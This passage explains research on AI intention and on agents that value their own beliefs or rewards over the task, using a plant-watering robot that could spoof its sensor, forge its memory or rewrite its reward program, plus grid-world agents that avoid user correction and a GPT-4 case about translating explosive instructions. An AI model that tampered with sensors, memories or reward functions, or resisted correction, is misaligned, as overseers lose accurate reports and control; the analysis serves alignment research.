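A graph of the agent's causal model gives a quick way to rule out intentions. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if a directed path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. In the robot's graph, arrows run from its decision to the soil, from the soil to the sensor and camera, from these to the belief, and from the belief to utility. The spoof adds another path from the decision to the belief, one that bypasses the soil. Watering may also leave a puddle on the windowsill, but if the puddle affects nothing the robot values, no path leads from it to utility, so the robot cannot intend it.

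They also prove that for any graph with such a path, some choice of probabilities and causal relations makes the agent intend the outcome. With other choices, the agent may not intend it. The robot's graph is the same at $c = 1$ and $c = 3$, and wet soil lies on a path to utility in it, but the robot intends wet soil only at $c = 3$.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) had already used the same criterion for what it calls an "instrumental control incentive", which exists when an agent can influence its utility through a particular variable. The incentive is present if expected utility changes when the agent's best decision is kept in place but the variable takes the value it would have had under a different decision. At $c = 3$ the robot waters. If the soil still stayed as dry as idling would have left it, the robot's utility would fall from 8 to −2, so the incentive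 exists. At $c = 1$ the robot spoofs, and wetting the soil without its knowledge would not change its utility, so the incentive is absent.

Ward and colleagues conclude from the shared criterion that their notion of intention corresponds to instrumental goals, or means. Intentions still differ from incentives, because an incentive concerns what an agent following the best policy could gain or lose through a variable, while an intention concerns the agent's reasons for the policy it actually follows.

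### Inferring intention from behaviour

So far the test has required the agent's values and its model of the world. For a trained system, both are unknown. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioural version. An observer records what the system does, then fixes an outcome at the value that this behaviour would have produced, and looks again. If the system now does something else, it behaviourally intended the outcome, subject to the same requirement of minimality. In symbols, let $\Gamma$ be the function that gives the system's policy for each version of the environment, and let $M$ be the original environment. The condition is

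$$\Gamma(M) \ne \Gamma(M_{Y_{\pi|W}}).$$

Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural and subjective versions agree under two assumptions. The agent must be robustly optimal, meaning it maximizes expected utility after every possible intervention. It must also prefer its policy to the alternative only when the policy does strictly better, so it chooses the alternative when the two tie.

Fixing outcomes at the values that $\pi$ would produce does not change how good $\pi$ is. If an optimal agent then switches to another policy, that policy must have become at least as good as $\pi$, as the subjective condition requires. Conversely, if fixing the outcomes makes the alternative strictly better, an optimal agent will switch to it. The assumption about ties covers the case where the two are equally good.

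Few real systems nearly meet these assumptions, but a system can pass the behavioural test without meeting them. A thermostat passes because it turns off the boiler if something else heats the room. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, and hold that ascribing intentions this way is more appropriate the better a system fits the description of a rational agent. Experiments that change a language model's beliefs about its grader rely on similar reasoning.

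They first apply the test to agents trained on CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game in which the player avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In the standard version, the agent starts at the left end of the level and the coin is always at the right. Di Langosco and colleagues placed the coin directly in front of a trained agent, which still carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its run. It might still have been one of several reasons, but checking every set of outcomes that includes the coin would be infeasible. Another agent, trained with coins in many different places, no longer headed for the end when a coin lay in front of it, so by the behavioural test it intended to get the coin.

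That result does not show which of the three targets the second agent had. Putting a coin in front of it makes both the coin and the reward for the coin easy to get, just as watering the plants for a robot provides both the wet soil and the belief. To test whether the agent wanted the coin or the reward, an experimenter would have to provide one without the other.

### GPT-4 and the translated instructions

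Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. A user who feared they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user to seek medical help.

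In another conversation, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit and stopped if the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but kept trying if the user mentioned an apple instead. It was then told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it had to get the user to say "monkey" first, and it turned to "banana" once the user had done so. Getting the user to say "monkey" was therefore a means to getting them to say "banana". These conversations are demonstrations, so they don't show how reliably GPT-4 behaves this way.

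The test fails in a case about C-4, a plastic explosive. A user asked GPT-4 to translate instructions for making C-4 from French into English, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Its behaviour changed once the user was guaranteed to know how to make the explosive, so the test, taken literally, implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach the user how to make it.

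Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. If so, it was like a man who plans to kill his uncle and, on the way, accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. The man did not intend to kill his uncle by running him over, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have understood the instructions from the start, and the mention of C-4 shifted its priority from being helpful to avoiding harm. In that case, Ward and colleagues allow that it may have intended to teach the user.

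On either explanation, the added sentence guaranteed an outcome but also gave GPT-4 new information or changed what it was trying to do, and either could have caused the refusal. A better test would have named C-4 in both versions of the request and varied only whether the user already knew how to make it. Tests of whether a model pursues a task or a reward have the same problem, because telling a model that its reward is certain may also lead it to treat the situation as a possible test.

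### Whether a means is enough of a commitment

The belief-targeting robot waters the plants at $c = 3$, but it would stop if the cost of spoofing fell by slightly more than 1. One might object that an aim it would give up so easily is too weak to count as an intention.

The philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention gives this objection some support. He treats intentions as parts of plans, which let people settle matters in advance and coordinate what they do. Someone who intends to fly home on Sunday has to work out how to reach the airport, and can rule out a limousine that leaves while they are meeting a friend. Plans would be of little use if people kept reconsidering them, so Bratman calls resistance to reconsideration "a defining feature of intention" in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992).

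Some formal theories are stricter. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) describes an influential definition by Cohen and Levesque, which treats an intention as a kind of persistent goal. An agent gives up such a goal only after coming to believe that it is achieved or impossible. When spoofing becomes easy, the belief-targeting robot gives up watering while the soil is still dry and the can is full, so by this definition it never had a persistent goal of wetting the soil.

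Bratman's own account is less strict. At $c = 3$, the robot's aim does much of what he expects an intention to do. The robot has to work out how to fill the can, and if it has only one tank of water left, it will not use that water to mop the floor. Bratman also does not think that an intention must survive every change of circumstances. He imagines going to the theatre and learning on the way that he could hear a string quartet instead. An attractive new option like this can prompt him to reconsider, and he may reasonably change his plan without this showing that he never intended to see the play.

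Reconsidering takes time and can disrupt other plans. Bratman distinguishes cases in which the benefit of changing course would outweigh these drawbacks from cases in which it would not. If the price of spoofing falls from 3 to 1, the robot can gain 1 by switching. It should reconsider if doing so would lose it 0.4, but if it would lose 1.5, it does better to carry on watering, even though it would choose the spoof if it stopped to think. Bratman adds that people seldom calculate whether to reconsider. They rely on habits, which are reasonable if they serve people well enough over the long run. A robot with such habits would keep watering through small changes in the price of spoofing.

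Formal theories can also allow conditional commitments. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, contrast "fanatical" commitment, which ends only when the goal is achieved or impossible, with a "relativized" kind that an agent may also drop when it believes that other conditions hold. The belief-targeting robot could have a relativized commitment to water the plants unless it finds an easier way to become convinced that they are wet.

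The objection also applies an account of intentions for the future to a question about the intention with which an agent acts. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) argues that people can do something intentionally without having intended to do it. He imagines playing two difficult video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. The games are linked so that he cannot hit both targets, and he knows this. He can reasonably try for both, since that improves his chance of hitting one, but he cannot rationally intend to hit both. If he hits the first target through skill, he hits it intentionally, even though he no more intended to hit it than to hit the other.

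According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman says in a later book that the phrase "with the intention" is ambiguous, and that in one sense it requires only that a desire for the result guides what the agent does. In this sense, the belief-targeting robot could act with the intention of wetting the soil even if it lacked the settled commitment that a plan involves. Hugh McCann objected that Bratman's distinction multiplies intention-like states and fails to explain what the different uses of "intention" have in common. Other philosophers put less weight on commitment. Tenenbaum argues in *Minimalism about Intention* that intentions should have a far more modest role in the theory of practical rationality, and that the main role should return to actions. Ashton and Franklin point out that Duff's conditions for acting with an intention don't explicitly require planning.

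Like the belief-targeting robot, a task-valuing robot will change methods, putting down its watering can as soon as it finds a better hose. It stays committed to wet soil when it does so, whereas the belief-targeting robot stays committed only to the belief. Similarly, someone who plans to take a cab to the airport may accept a lift from a friend at the last minute. They did intend to take the cab, but only as a way of catching their flight.

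## When wanting the belief and wanting the task lead to the same acts

A belief-targeting robot would stop caring for the plants as soon as it found an easier way to become convinced that their soil was wet. But if the robot will remember what it did and reason correctly from its evidence, it can expect to end the day more confident of wet soil only by making wet soil more likely. Under one further condition on how it values confidence, it will make the same choices as a task-valuing robot.

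### Why the expected belief equals the chance of success

Suppose careful watering leaves the soil wet with probability 0.8. If the robot neglects the plants, rain through an open window wets the soil with probability 0.1. In the evening the robot checks the sensor, which is right with probability 0.9 whether the soil is wet or dry.

After careful watering, the sensor reads "wet" with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The probability that the soil is wet and the sensor reads "wet" is 0.72, so a "wet" reading raises the robot's credence to 0.72/0.74, or about 0.97. A "dry" reading has probability 0.26 and lowers the credence to 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31. In the morning the robot doesn't know which reading it will get, but it can average the two credences, weighted by their probabilities. The average is 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.8, the probability that watering works. After neglect, the credence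 will be 0.5 with probability 0.18 and about 0.01 with probability 0.82, and these average to 0.1.

The match does not depend on these numbers. Let $T$ be the event that the task is done, $a$ the act, and $e$ the rest of the evidence that the agent will have by evening. If it remembers $a$ and updates by Bayes' rule, its final credence $C$ is $P(T \mid e, a)$. Its expected final credence is then

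$$\mathbb{E}[C \mid a] = \sum_e P(e \mid a)\,P(T \mid e, a) = \sum_e P(T, e \mid a) = P(T \mid a).$$

The first step averages the final credence over everything the agent might observe. The second multiplies each observation's probability by the probability of success given that observation, which gives the probability of both occurring. Adding these over all observations gives the probability of success. This is an instance of the law of total expectation.

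Now suppose the agent values its final credence linearly, so that a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 is worth as much to it as a rise from 0.8 to 0.9. It then ranks acts by $P(T \mid a)$, as a task-valuing agent does. If acts have downsides, the two agents still agree as long as both give the downsides the same weight. The proof also covers plans, such as "water, check the sensor, and water again if it reads dry", if $a$ stands for the whole plan.

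The probabilities in the proof are the agent's own, and they don't have to be accurate. If the watering can leaks and works only half the time, a robot that trusts it will make the same overconfident mistake whichever of the two sets of values it has. The proof requires only that the robot reason in the evening from the same assumptions it had in the morning, with the morning's act among its evidence.

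### Spoofing, with and without forgetting

If the robot neglects the plants and wraps a wet cloth around the sensor, the sensor will certainly read "wet". But the robot remembers the cloth, so the reading is no evidence about the soil, and its credence stays at 0.1. If it can also replace its memory of the afternoon with a memory of careful watering and an untouched sensor, it will trust the reading and reach a credence of about 0.97.

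| Act | Chance of wet soil | Expected later credence | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water carefully | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.74 |
| Neglect the plants | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Neglect, spoof and remember | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Neglect, spoof and forget | 0.1 | 0.97 | 1 |

The task-valuing robot waters the plants because it chooses the action most likely to make the soil wet. The belief-targeting robot chooses the action that maximizes its expected credence that the soil is wet. It waters the plants if it has to remember what it does, but neglects them if it can forget. Even without a complete false memory, if the robot can't recall whether it watered or neglected the plants, thinks both equally likely, and trusts the sensor, a "wet" reading brings its credence to 0.88.

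A robot that values the signal doesn't need to forget about the cloth. Its utility is the score itself, and the cloth makes the score 1 whether or not the robot knows why. Knowing about the cloth even helps this robot, because it can leave the cloth in place and stop watering for good.

Without a spoof, the signal-valuing robot ranks acts in the same order as the other two, because the chance of a "wet" reading, $0.1 + 0.8p$, rises with the act's probability of success, $p$. But careful watering raises its expected utility by only 0.56, compared with 0.7 for the others. If watering also had a downside worth 0.6 units of utility, the signal-valuing robot would skip it, while the others would still water.

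### Can the robot trust its memory?

A forged memory helps only if the robot trusts it later. Suppose the robot knows in the evening that it might have spoofed the sensor and forged its memory, and assigns this a probability of $q$ before it checks the reading. It remembers careful watering either way. After a "wet" reading its credence is

$$\frac{0.72(1-q) + 0.1q}{0.74(1-q) + q}.$$

The robot's credence after a "wet" reading is 0.97 with no suspicion, 0.47 at $q = 0.5$, and back to 0.1 at $q = 1$. Suspicion also reduces the benefit of honest watering, because the robot can't tell an honest "wet" reading from a forged one. Forging therefore remains the better choice until $q$ reaches about 0.70, where a "wet" reading leaves the robot with a credence of 0.31, no higher than a "dry" one would.

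If the robot's suspicion matched how often robots of its kind forge their memories, these robots would end up forging them about 70 percent of the time, with an average credence of 0.31. If they couldn't forge memories, they could water the plants and average 0.8. A belief-targeting robot that understood this would have reason to lock its memory before the afternoon began.

Orseau and Ring, in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, consider agents whose environment can rewrite their memories. They prove that an agent can sometimes detect a false history by finding an act in it that its own policy would not have chosen. They also show that this check is weak, because an environment can repeatedly cut off the end of the record and change the last remaining observation, and everything left will still fit the agent's policy.

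A robot that knows it would always rather spoof than water can infer that a memory of honest watering is false. A thorough forgery would therefore also have to remove the robot's knowledge that it could have spoofed. The robot would then expect itself to have watered and would find the false memory plausible.

### Deciding to believe

All this effort would be unnecessary if the robot could decide to believe that the soil was wet. In *Problems of the Self*, the philosopher Bernard Williams argues that nobody can do this, and that the obstacle is more than a limit of human psychology. Most people can't blush at will, but the idea of someone who could is coherent. Belief is different, he argues, because to believe something is to take it to be true. People who could choose their beliefs would know that they could choose false ones as easily as true ones, so they could not hold a belief as true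 while knowing that they had merely chosen it.

The course handout *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011) finds two arguments in this passage, one about the moment before the choice and one about the time after it. The second argument assumes that if I can believe at will, I must be able to know that I acquired some particular belief that way. Forgetting is a possible counterexample to this kind of assumption. I know that I forget things, but I can't pick out a particular fact that I have forgotten and still don't remember. The handout's reply is that forgetting isn't an action, whereas believing at will would have to be one. This reply would not cover a robot that deletes its own records, because deleting them is an action.

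*Believing at Will Is Possible* (2015) disagrees with Williams and discusses beliefs whose truth depends on someone holding them. A nervous speaker's belief that the talk will go well may be one. A robot's belief that the soil is wet is unlikely to be one, since believing it doesn't water the plants.

Williams accepts that people can produce beliefs in themselves indirectly, for example through drugs or hypnosis. He imagines a man whose son has almost certainly drowned and who wants to believe that his son is alive. Usually such a man wants his son to be alive, which Williams calls a "truth-centred" motive. A hypnotist can't help him, because he knows that hypnosis won't bring his son back. But the man might instead want the belief because life without it is unbearable. Williams thinks that visiting the hypnotist would then be coherent, though "very deeply irrational". A task-valuing agent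 has a motive like the first, and a belief-targeting agent has one like the second.

He also suggests a practical reason why such a plan tends to grow. Once the man believes that his son is alive, he will come across other beliefs that imply the opposite, and he will have to get rid of those too. He could instead avoid the evidence, but to do that he would have to know what is true. The robot has the same problem. If it forges its memory but leaves the camera running, the camera may show dry soil. If it keeps a record of which evidence to avoid, that record is evidence that the soil is dry.

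### Starting out too optimistic

An agent can remember everything, update by Bayes' rule, and still be overconfident if it started out too optimistic. *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) builds an economic theory on this possibility. People in the model enjoy looking forward to good outcomes, so optimism makes them happier now, but it also leads them to worse decisions, which make them less happy later. The paper defines optimal beliefs as those that maximize a person's average happiness over time, calculated with the true probabilities.

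Some optimism is usually beneficial under this definition. A person with accurate beliefs makes the best available decision, and a small departure from it does very little harm. But a small increase in the believed probability of a good outcome immediately adds to the pleasure of anticipation. Suppose optimism of size $x$ adds $0.2x$ to this pleasure and loses $x^2$ through worse decisions. At $x = 0.01$, the gain is 0.002 and the loss is 0.0001. The best amount of optimism is 0.1, where the gain exceeds the loss by 0.01.

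In one of the model's worked examples, investors can buy or bet against an asset that has a 75 percent chance of a good return. In equilibrium, 78 percent of the investors put this chance at 82 percent and buy the asset. The rest put it at 38 percent and bet against it. Nobody holds the accurate belief, because either inaccurate belief gives an investor something better to look forward to. This result holds within the model and is not yet evidence of how real investors think.

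These investors' beliefs obey the law of total expectation under their own probabilities, so they never expect to become more confident on average. They also do not know that their beliefs are biased. Brunnermeier and Parker treat the process that sets the beliefs as hard-wired and unconscious, which avoids the conflict that Williams describes.

The watering robot could be set up in the same way. Suppose it starts out convinced that careful watering works 95 percent of the time. It then ends the day with a credence in success of 0.99 after a "wet" reading and 0.68 after a "dry" one. Careful watering actually leaves the soil wet 80 percent of the time, and at that rate the robot's credence averages 0.91. The robot might never notice the bias. A belief-targeting robot with accurate beliefs would welcome this change. A task-valuing robot would gain nothing from it, and would lose if its new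 confidence later stopped it from watering again when it should.

Brunnermeier and Parker's investors also care about what eventually happens to them, which limits their optimism. A robot that values only its final belief lacks this limit, so it would prefer to start out certain of success.

Everitt and colleagues describe a safeguard against this sort of change. In one version of their design for belief-based rewards, an agent plans as if its present model of the world will keep guiding its acts, and it values future situations by the beliefs it would form under this model. It then has no reason to influence its later model. Switching to a more optimistic model would gain it nothing, because under the present model it would still believe that neglected plants are probably dry. The safeguard also matters because a new model may represent beliefs differently. In their example, (0.9, 0.1) means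 90 percent confidence in one state under one model and 90 percent confidence in the opposite state under another. A reward function that still interpreted the numbers the old way would then reward the opposite behaviour.

### When only enough confidence counts

The equality between expected credence and the chance of success concerns only the average final credence. An agent that doesn't value credence proportionally may also care how its final credence varies around that average. Suppose the robot gets 1 if its final credence reaches some threshold and 0 otherwise. It has watered carefully, so its credence is 0.8, and it can choose whether to look at the sensor.

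| Threshold | Value of not looking | Value of looking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.74 |

At a threshold of 0.9, the robot isn't confident enough yet, but a "wet" reading would raise its credence to 0.97, so it chooses to look even if it can do nothing about a "dry" reading. At a threshold of 0.75, it is already confident enough, and looking could only make a difference by dropping its credence below the threshold, so it refuses. It also refuses when there is no sharp threshold, if each further increase in credence adds less utility than the one before. For example, if utility is the square root of credence, the expected utility is about 0.894 without looking and 0.874 with looking.

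Refusing to look can harm the plants. Suppose the robot could water a second time, which would lower its utility by 0.2 and have an 80 percent chance of wetting soil that is still dry. A task-valuing robot would look, and would water again only after a "dry" reading. This plan raises the chance of wet soil from 0.8 to about 0.94, for a net gain in expected utility of about 0.09. The belief-targeting robot with a threshold of 0.75 does better by not looking, because if it looked, it would have to water again 26 percent of the time to regain the confidence it already had.

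A threshold can also lead the robot to choose a worse method. Suppose a buried drip feed wets the roots 85 percent of the time, but no instrument can check the result. At a threshold of 0.9, the drip feed is worth 0 because the robot will never be more than 85 percent sure it worked. The watering can is worth 0.74, so the robot uses the can even though the can works less often. A belief-targeting robot that valued outcomes in proportion to its credence in success would choose the drip feed, as a task-valuing robot would.

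The robot may even prefer a poorer sensor. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow study a prosecutor who wants a rational judge to convict. Bayes' rule fixes the judge's average belief, but the prosecutor can still raise the chance of conviction by choosing which evidence to gather, because the judge's decision isn't proportional to that belief. Our robot chooses the evidence, as the prosecutor does, and must later judge it. With a perfect sensor, it has an 80 percent chance of reaching a belief threshold of 0.9. Suppose instead that the sensor always recognizes wet soil but also reads "wet" for 44 percent of dry soil. The robot then gets a "wet" reading about 89 percent of the time, and each one leaves it just over 90 percent sure. It knows the sensor's error rates and draws no false conclusion from the readings.

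### Do people avoid information?

People sometimes refuse free information. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017), in *Information Avoidance*, review research on people who know that information is available and would avoid it even if it were free. In an experiment by Ganguly and Tasoff, participants could learn whether they had either of two incurable herpes viruses. Five percent gave up $10 to avoid the result for one virus, and 16 percent did so for the other, which most participants considered more serious. Eil and Rao had participants take an IQ test or have other participants rate their looks, then gave them a hint about how they had done. Those who got a disappointing hint were less likely to ask for the full result, and some paid to avoid it.

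These results suggest that people value some beliefs for their own sake, but not that they value only beliefs. The participants presumably also wanted to be free of herpes. People are more likely to seek information when they can act on it. Golman and colleagues describe a study by Yaniv and colleagues in which 33 to 47 percent of people wanted a genetic test for an untreatable condition, compared with 80 to 93 percent when a treatment was available. Our task-valuing robot likewise has a reason to look at the sensor when it could water again.

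Golman and colleagues connect the threshold case to work by Kőszegi. If people sort themselves into broad categories, such as healthy or ill, someone just inside the better category has little to gain from more information and a lot to lose. Golman and colleagues are more critical of the idea that each gain in confidence is worth less than the last. That idea predicts that people will almost always avoid information that can't change their decisions, but participants in an experiment by Eliaz and Schotter paid for such information. Golman and colleagues suggest that curiosity may be the reason. A robot with a threshold of 0.9 would pay for it too, so paying doesn't by itself show that someone cares about the truth.

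### How a belief-targeting agent might show itself

If an agent remembers its acts, updates its beliefs correctly and values believing it succeeded in proportion to its confidence, an observer can't tell from its choices among ordinary ways of doing the task whether it values the task or the belief. To find out, the observer would have to look for situations where one of these conditions fails, or offer the agent a chance to break one.

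One such situation is a job whose results are only partly visible afterwards. Suppose a robot has to water five pots, only the first has a sensor, and the robot's log will read "all watered" whatever it does. If the robot will have only the log to go on for the other four, a belief-targeting robot waters the first pot and skips the rest. With a reliable memory it would water all five, because it would know which ones it had skipped. Neglecting what it can't observe is therefore a sign of a belief-targeting agent mainly when the agent's memory is poor. A task-valuing robot might also skip the four pots if it wrongly thought they didn't need water, so an observer should first check that it knows they do.

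Refusing a check is stronger evidence that an agent values the belief rather than the task when the check takes no time or resources and the agent could use the result. An agent that values the task has no reason to refuse such a check, because it can always ignore the result. But accepting the check doesn't show that an agent values the task. An agent that values believing it succeeded, in proportion to how confident it is, also accepts the check. So does one that values only reaching a certain level of confidence and still needs the result to get there.

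An offer to forget can expose a belief-targeting robot even if it accepts checks. Suppose the robot has watered carefully, but the sensor reads "dry" and its credence that it succeeded falls from 0.8 to 0.31. Someone offers to delete the reading, along with any record of the deletion. If the robot won't later take the missing reading as a bad sign, its credence will return to 0.8. A belief-targeting robot that assigns value in proportion to its credence accepts, unless watering again would raise its credence more with acceptable drawbacks. A task-valuing robot gains nothing from the deletion and may need the reading to know that it should water again.

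People may do something similar without being offered the chance. In four experiments by Shu and Gino, which Golman and colleagues also review, participants could earn more by overstating how well they had done on a task. Those who cheated went on to remember fewer items from a moral code they had read, even when the experimenters paid them to remember accurately.

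## The claim that every agent cares only about its beliefs

An offer to forget exposes a belief-targeting robot only if some other kind of robot would refuse it, and a sceptic may doubt that there is any other kind. An agent can compare wet soil with dry soil only as its own model represents them. If the model is wrong, the agent will pursue the wrong thing and feel just as satisfied, like the task-valuing robot with the empty tank and the jammed sensor. On this view every agent, people included, pursues the belief that things are as it wants them to be, so there is no real difference between valuing the task and valuing the belief.

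An agent can care whether it is in a perfect illusion even though, as the sceptic says, it couldn't tell from the inside. In the morning, the robot can represent two possible evenings, one with wet soil and one with dry soil, and predict that it will believe the soil is wet in both. Its model still distinguishes the two evenings, so the robot can prefer one to the other in the morning, despite not knowing in the evening which one it got.

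### Belief as a guide and belief as a goal

Let $s$ stand for a complete way the day might end, including the state of the soil, the sensor and the robot's own memory. Let $T(s)$ be 1 if the soil is wet in $s$ and 0 if it is dry, and let $C(s)$ be the robot's credence in $s$ that the soil is wet. The task-valuing and belief-targeting robots then rank an act $a$ by

$$V_{\text{task}}(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,T(s) \qquad\text{and}\qquad V_{\text{belief}}(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,C(s).$$

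Both formulas use the robot's present beliefs, the probabilities $P(s \mid a)$, to guide its choice. Only the second also assigns value to a belief, the one the robot will have in the evening. With the same present beliefs, the first formula gives the plan to neglect the plants, spoof the sensor and forge the memory a value of 0.1, the chance of wet soil, while the second gives it a value of about 0.97, the expected later credence.

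*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* draws a similar contrast for reward. Its "utility agent" uses the same probabilities $B(s \mid a)$ as its reward maximizer but ranks actions by $\sum_s B(s \mid a)\,u(s)$, which doesn't include the observed reward.

The sceptic's argument also applies to the belief-targeting robot. It can't yet inspect tonight's belief or tonight's soil, so it has to predict both from its present model. If predicting something through a model meant caring only about the model, this robot wouldn't care about tonight's belief either, even though that belief is its target.

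A sceptic might reply that every agent wants the belief it has immediately after deciding, but this only redescribes the task-valuing agent and leaves it different from an agent that wants tonight's belief. When the robot decides to water carefully, it becomes 80 percent sure that the soil will be wet. When it decides to forge its memory, it becomes only 10 percent sure, because it hasn't forged anything yet. These probabilities are the values of $V_{\text{task}}$, so an agent that chose by them would refuse the forgery, as a task-valuing agent does. An agent that wanted tonight's belief would accept it.

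### Butler's reply to the hedonists

Psychological hedonism is the theory that people ultimately desire only their own pleasure. A familiar argument for it is that getting what we want usually pleases us, so the pleasure must be what we wanted all along. The argument that every agent cares only about its beliefs has the same form. An agent that succeeds, as far as it can tell, also believes that it succeeded, so the belief must have been its goal.

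Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, answered the hedonists in his *Fifteen Sermons* of 1726. He observed that the pleasure of getting a thing depends on a prior appetite for it. Eating food pleases a hungry person more than swallowing a stone would, because hunger is an appetite for food. Similarly, news that a lost child is safe relieves the parents only because they already wanted the child to be safe.

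Butler's reply shows that "people want only the pleasure" doesn't follow from "success pleases", but it doesn't refute hedonism outright. Elliott Sober objected in *Hedonism and Butler's Stone* (1992) that a person might want food only because they expect eating to bring pleasure. The pleasure would still depend on a desire for food, but they would want food only as a means. Butler therefore leaves open that some people want only pleasure. Likewise, a belief-targeting agent is possible, but the fact that successful agents tend to believe they have succeeded is no reason to think that all agents are belief-targeting.

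Hibbard gives the example of his own dogs. When they are out of sight, he uses his mental model to infer from their silence that they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. But he wants the dogs to be well, so he would avoid any delusion that kept him from knowing how they were.

### An agent that declines the delusion box

Several designs for artificial agents try to make the agent value the state of the world rather than a reward. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed "observation-utility maximizers", which assign a utility to their whole history of actions and observations, so two histories with the same rewards can have different utilities.

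Everitt and colleagues describe a grid world where an agent can add fake diamonds to its own view. A reward function with access to the history could reward the agent only if it takes one step up, then moves right, and then stops. A detour to make fake diamonds would show up in the history, and the agent would lose the reward. But anyone who could write such a function would already know the right moves and could program them directly. Dewey also points out that any agent can be written as an observation-utility maximizer. The utility of a history could be the sum of its rewards, and an agent with that utility function would have an incentive to use a delusion box.

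Hibbard adds a step. His agent first learns a model of its environment from its history and then computes utility from what the model implies about the world. Let $h$ be the history, $q$ the most probable model given that history, and $z$ a possible sequence of the model's internal states, which may include things the agent never observes. The utility of the history is

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\,u_q(h,z).$$

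In one of Hibbard's examples, the environment contains a variable that is either true or false. It takes a new random value every fourth step and keeps that value in between. The agent gets 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next value and 0 otherwise. It normally observes the variable, but it can overwrite its observation with anything it likes, which gives it a simple delusion box. It reaches its decision as follows:

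1. During a training period, it tries out the box. When it overwrites the observation for a step or two and then stops, the old value comes back. Something other than the observation must have stored that value, so the agent's model comes to include a variable out in the world.
2. After training, it switches to its permanent utility function, which compares each prediction with the variable in the model.
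3. It works out what it would get by watching honestly. It would be right on three steps out of four and right half the time on the fourth, for an average of (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875.
4. It works out what it would get by leaving the box on. It would lose track of the variable and have to guess, for an average of 0.5.

The agent therefore leaves the box off. An agent that compared its predictions with its observations would leave it on, because it could overwrite every observation to match its prediction, for an average of 1. In Hibbard's other example, the agent has to match a variable that it never observes and must infer from two variables that it does observe. Blinding itself would make its guesses worse there too.

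Hibbard relies on examples and doesn't prove that a broad class of agents would behave this way. He also notes that the agent needs to keep watching only because the environment is partly random. In a fully predictable world that it had already learned, the agent would gain nothing by watching, so it could use the box without losing anything.

An agent whose utility is computed from beliefs doesn't have to be willing to deceive itself. Hibbard's formula is an example. If $u_q$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, then $u(h)$ is the probability of success given the history. This can differ from the agent's final credence because the history includes everything the agent did. Suppose the watering robot used the formula to judge a plan to neglect the plants, spoof the sensor and forge its memory. All three acts would be in the history, so the model would put the chance of wet soil at 0.1. The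 robot's actual credence that evening would be 0.97 because of the forged record, but the formula doesn't use that credence.

### Judging the future by the present reward function

A robot might also tamper with the program that computes its reward. Everitt and colleagues describe a defence that they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on agents able to rewrite any part of their own code. Write $\Theta_t$ for the settings of the reward function at time $t$, and $R(S_t; \Theta)$ for the reward that settings $\Theta$ would give to the state of the world at that time. An ordinary reward maximizer planning at time $k$ adds up $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$ over future times, so it gains by changing the later settings. The alternative is to add up

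$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_k),$$

which scores every future state by the settings in force now. A robot that planned to make its program always output 1 would have to judge the resulting dry soil by the present program. Tomasik suggests, more tentatively, that the difference between agents that wirehead and agents that don't comes down to this, whether they evaluate an act by the standard they will have after it or the one they have before it.

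Another version of the grid world shows what the defence can and can't do. Its designers want diamonds, but the initial settings mistakenly reward rocks. The agent can flip the settings by standing on them or correct them by visiting the user.

| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| By whatever settings will be in force later | Makes both rocks and diamonds pay, then collects both |
| By the present settings, anticipating that new settings would change its later acts | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
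| By the present settings, as if they would also govern its later acts | Lets the user correct it and collects diamonds |

The agent in the second row has no interest in fooling itself. It cares about the state of the grid, but it values the wrong objects and resists having that mistake corrected. The agent in the third row has no reason to seek or resist a change in its settings, provided that the settings affect the world only through the agent's own actions and that the reward depends only on the state of the world. The first condition would fail if, for example, other agents could read the settings, because the agent might then change them to convince others that it would cooperate.

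In a related result, Hibbard proves that an agent will never replace its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict gain under that function and nothing in its environment can read or alter its program.

None of this protects the moisture sensor from tampering. If the robot's present reward function scores the sensor's reading, a wet cloth on the sensor still gets a high score under that function. The designer has to choose correctly both when the agent evaluates an outcome and what it evaluates.

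### What the designs leave open

An agent that values the world can still do badly if its model of the world is poor. Hibbard says that someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer has a much simpler problem than wireheading.

The utility function also has to pick out the right part of the model. Hibbard's designer writes it before the agent has learned any model, so the agent has to match its terms to parts of the model later. If the function gives 1 when John Smith is healthy, the agent has to find what corresponds to John Smith and to his health. It might find nothing, several candidates, or the wrong thing. Everitt and Hutter construct a utility function that depends only on the state of the world and still favours wireheading, because the reward sensor is part of the world and the function scores what the sensor shows. The robot's memory is also part of the world, which is why $C(s)$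 could appear in a formula about states. This leaves open what makes a learned goal refer to the soil and not to the sensor or the memory.

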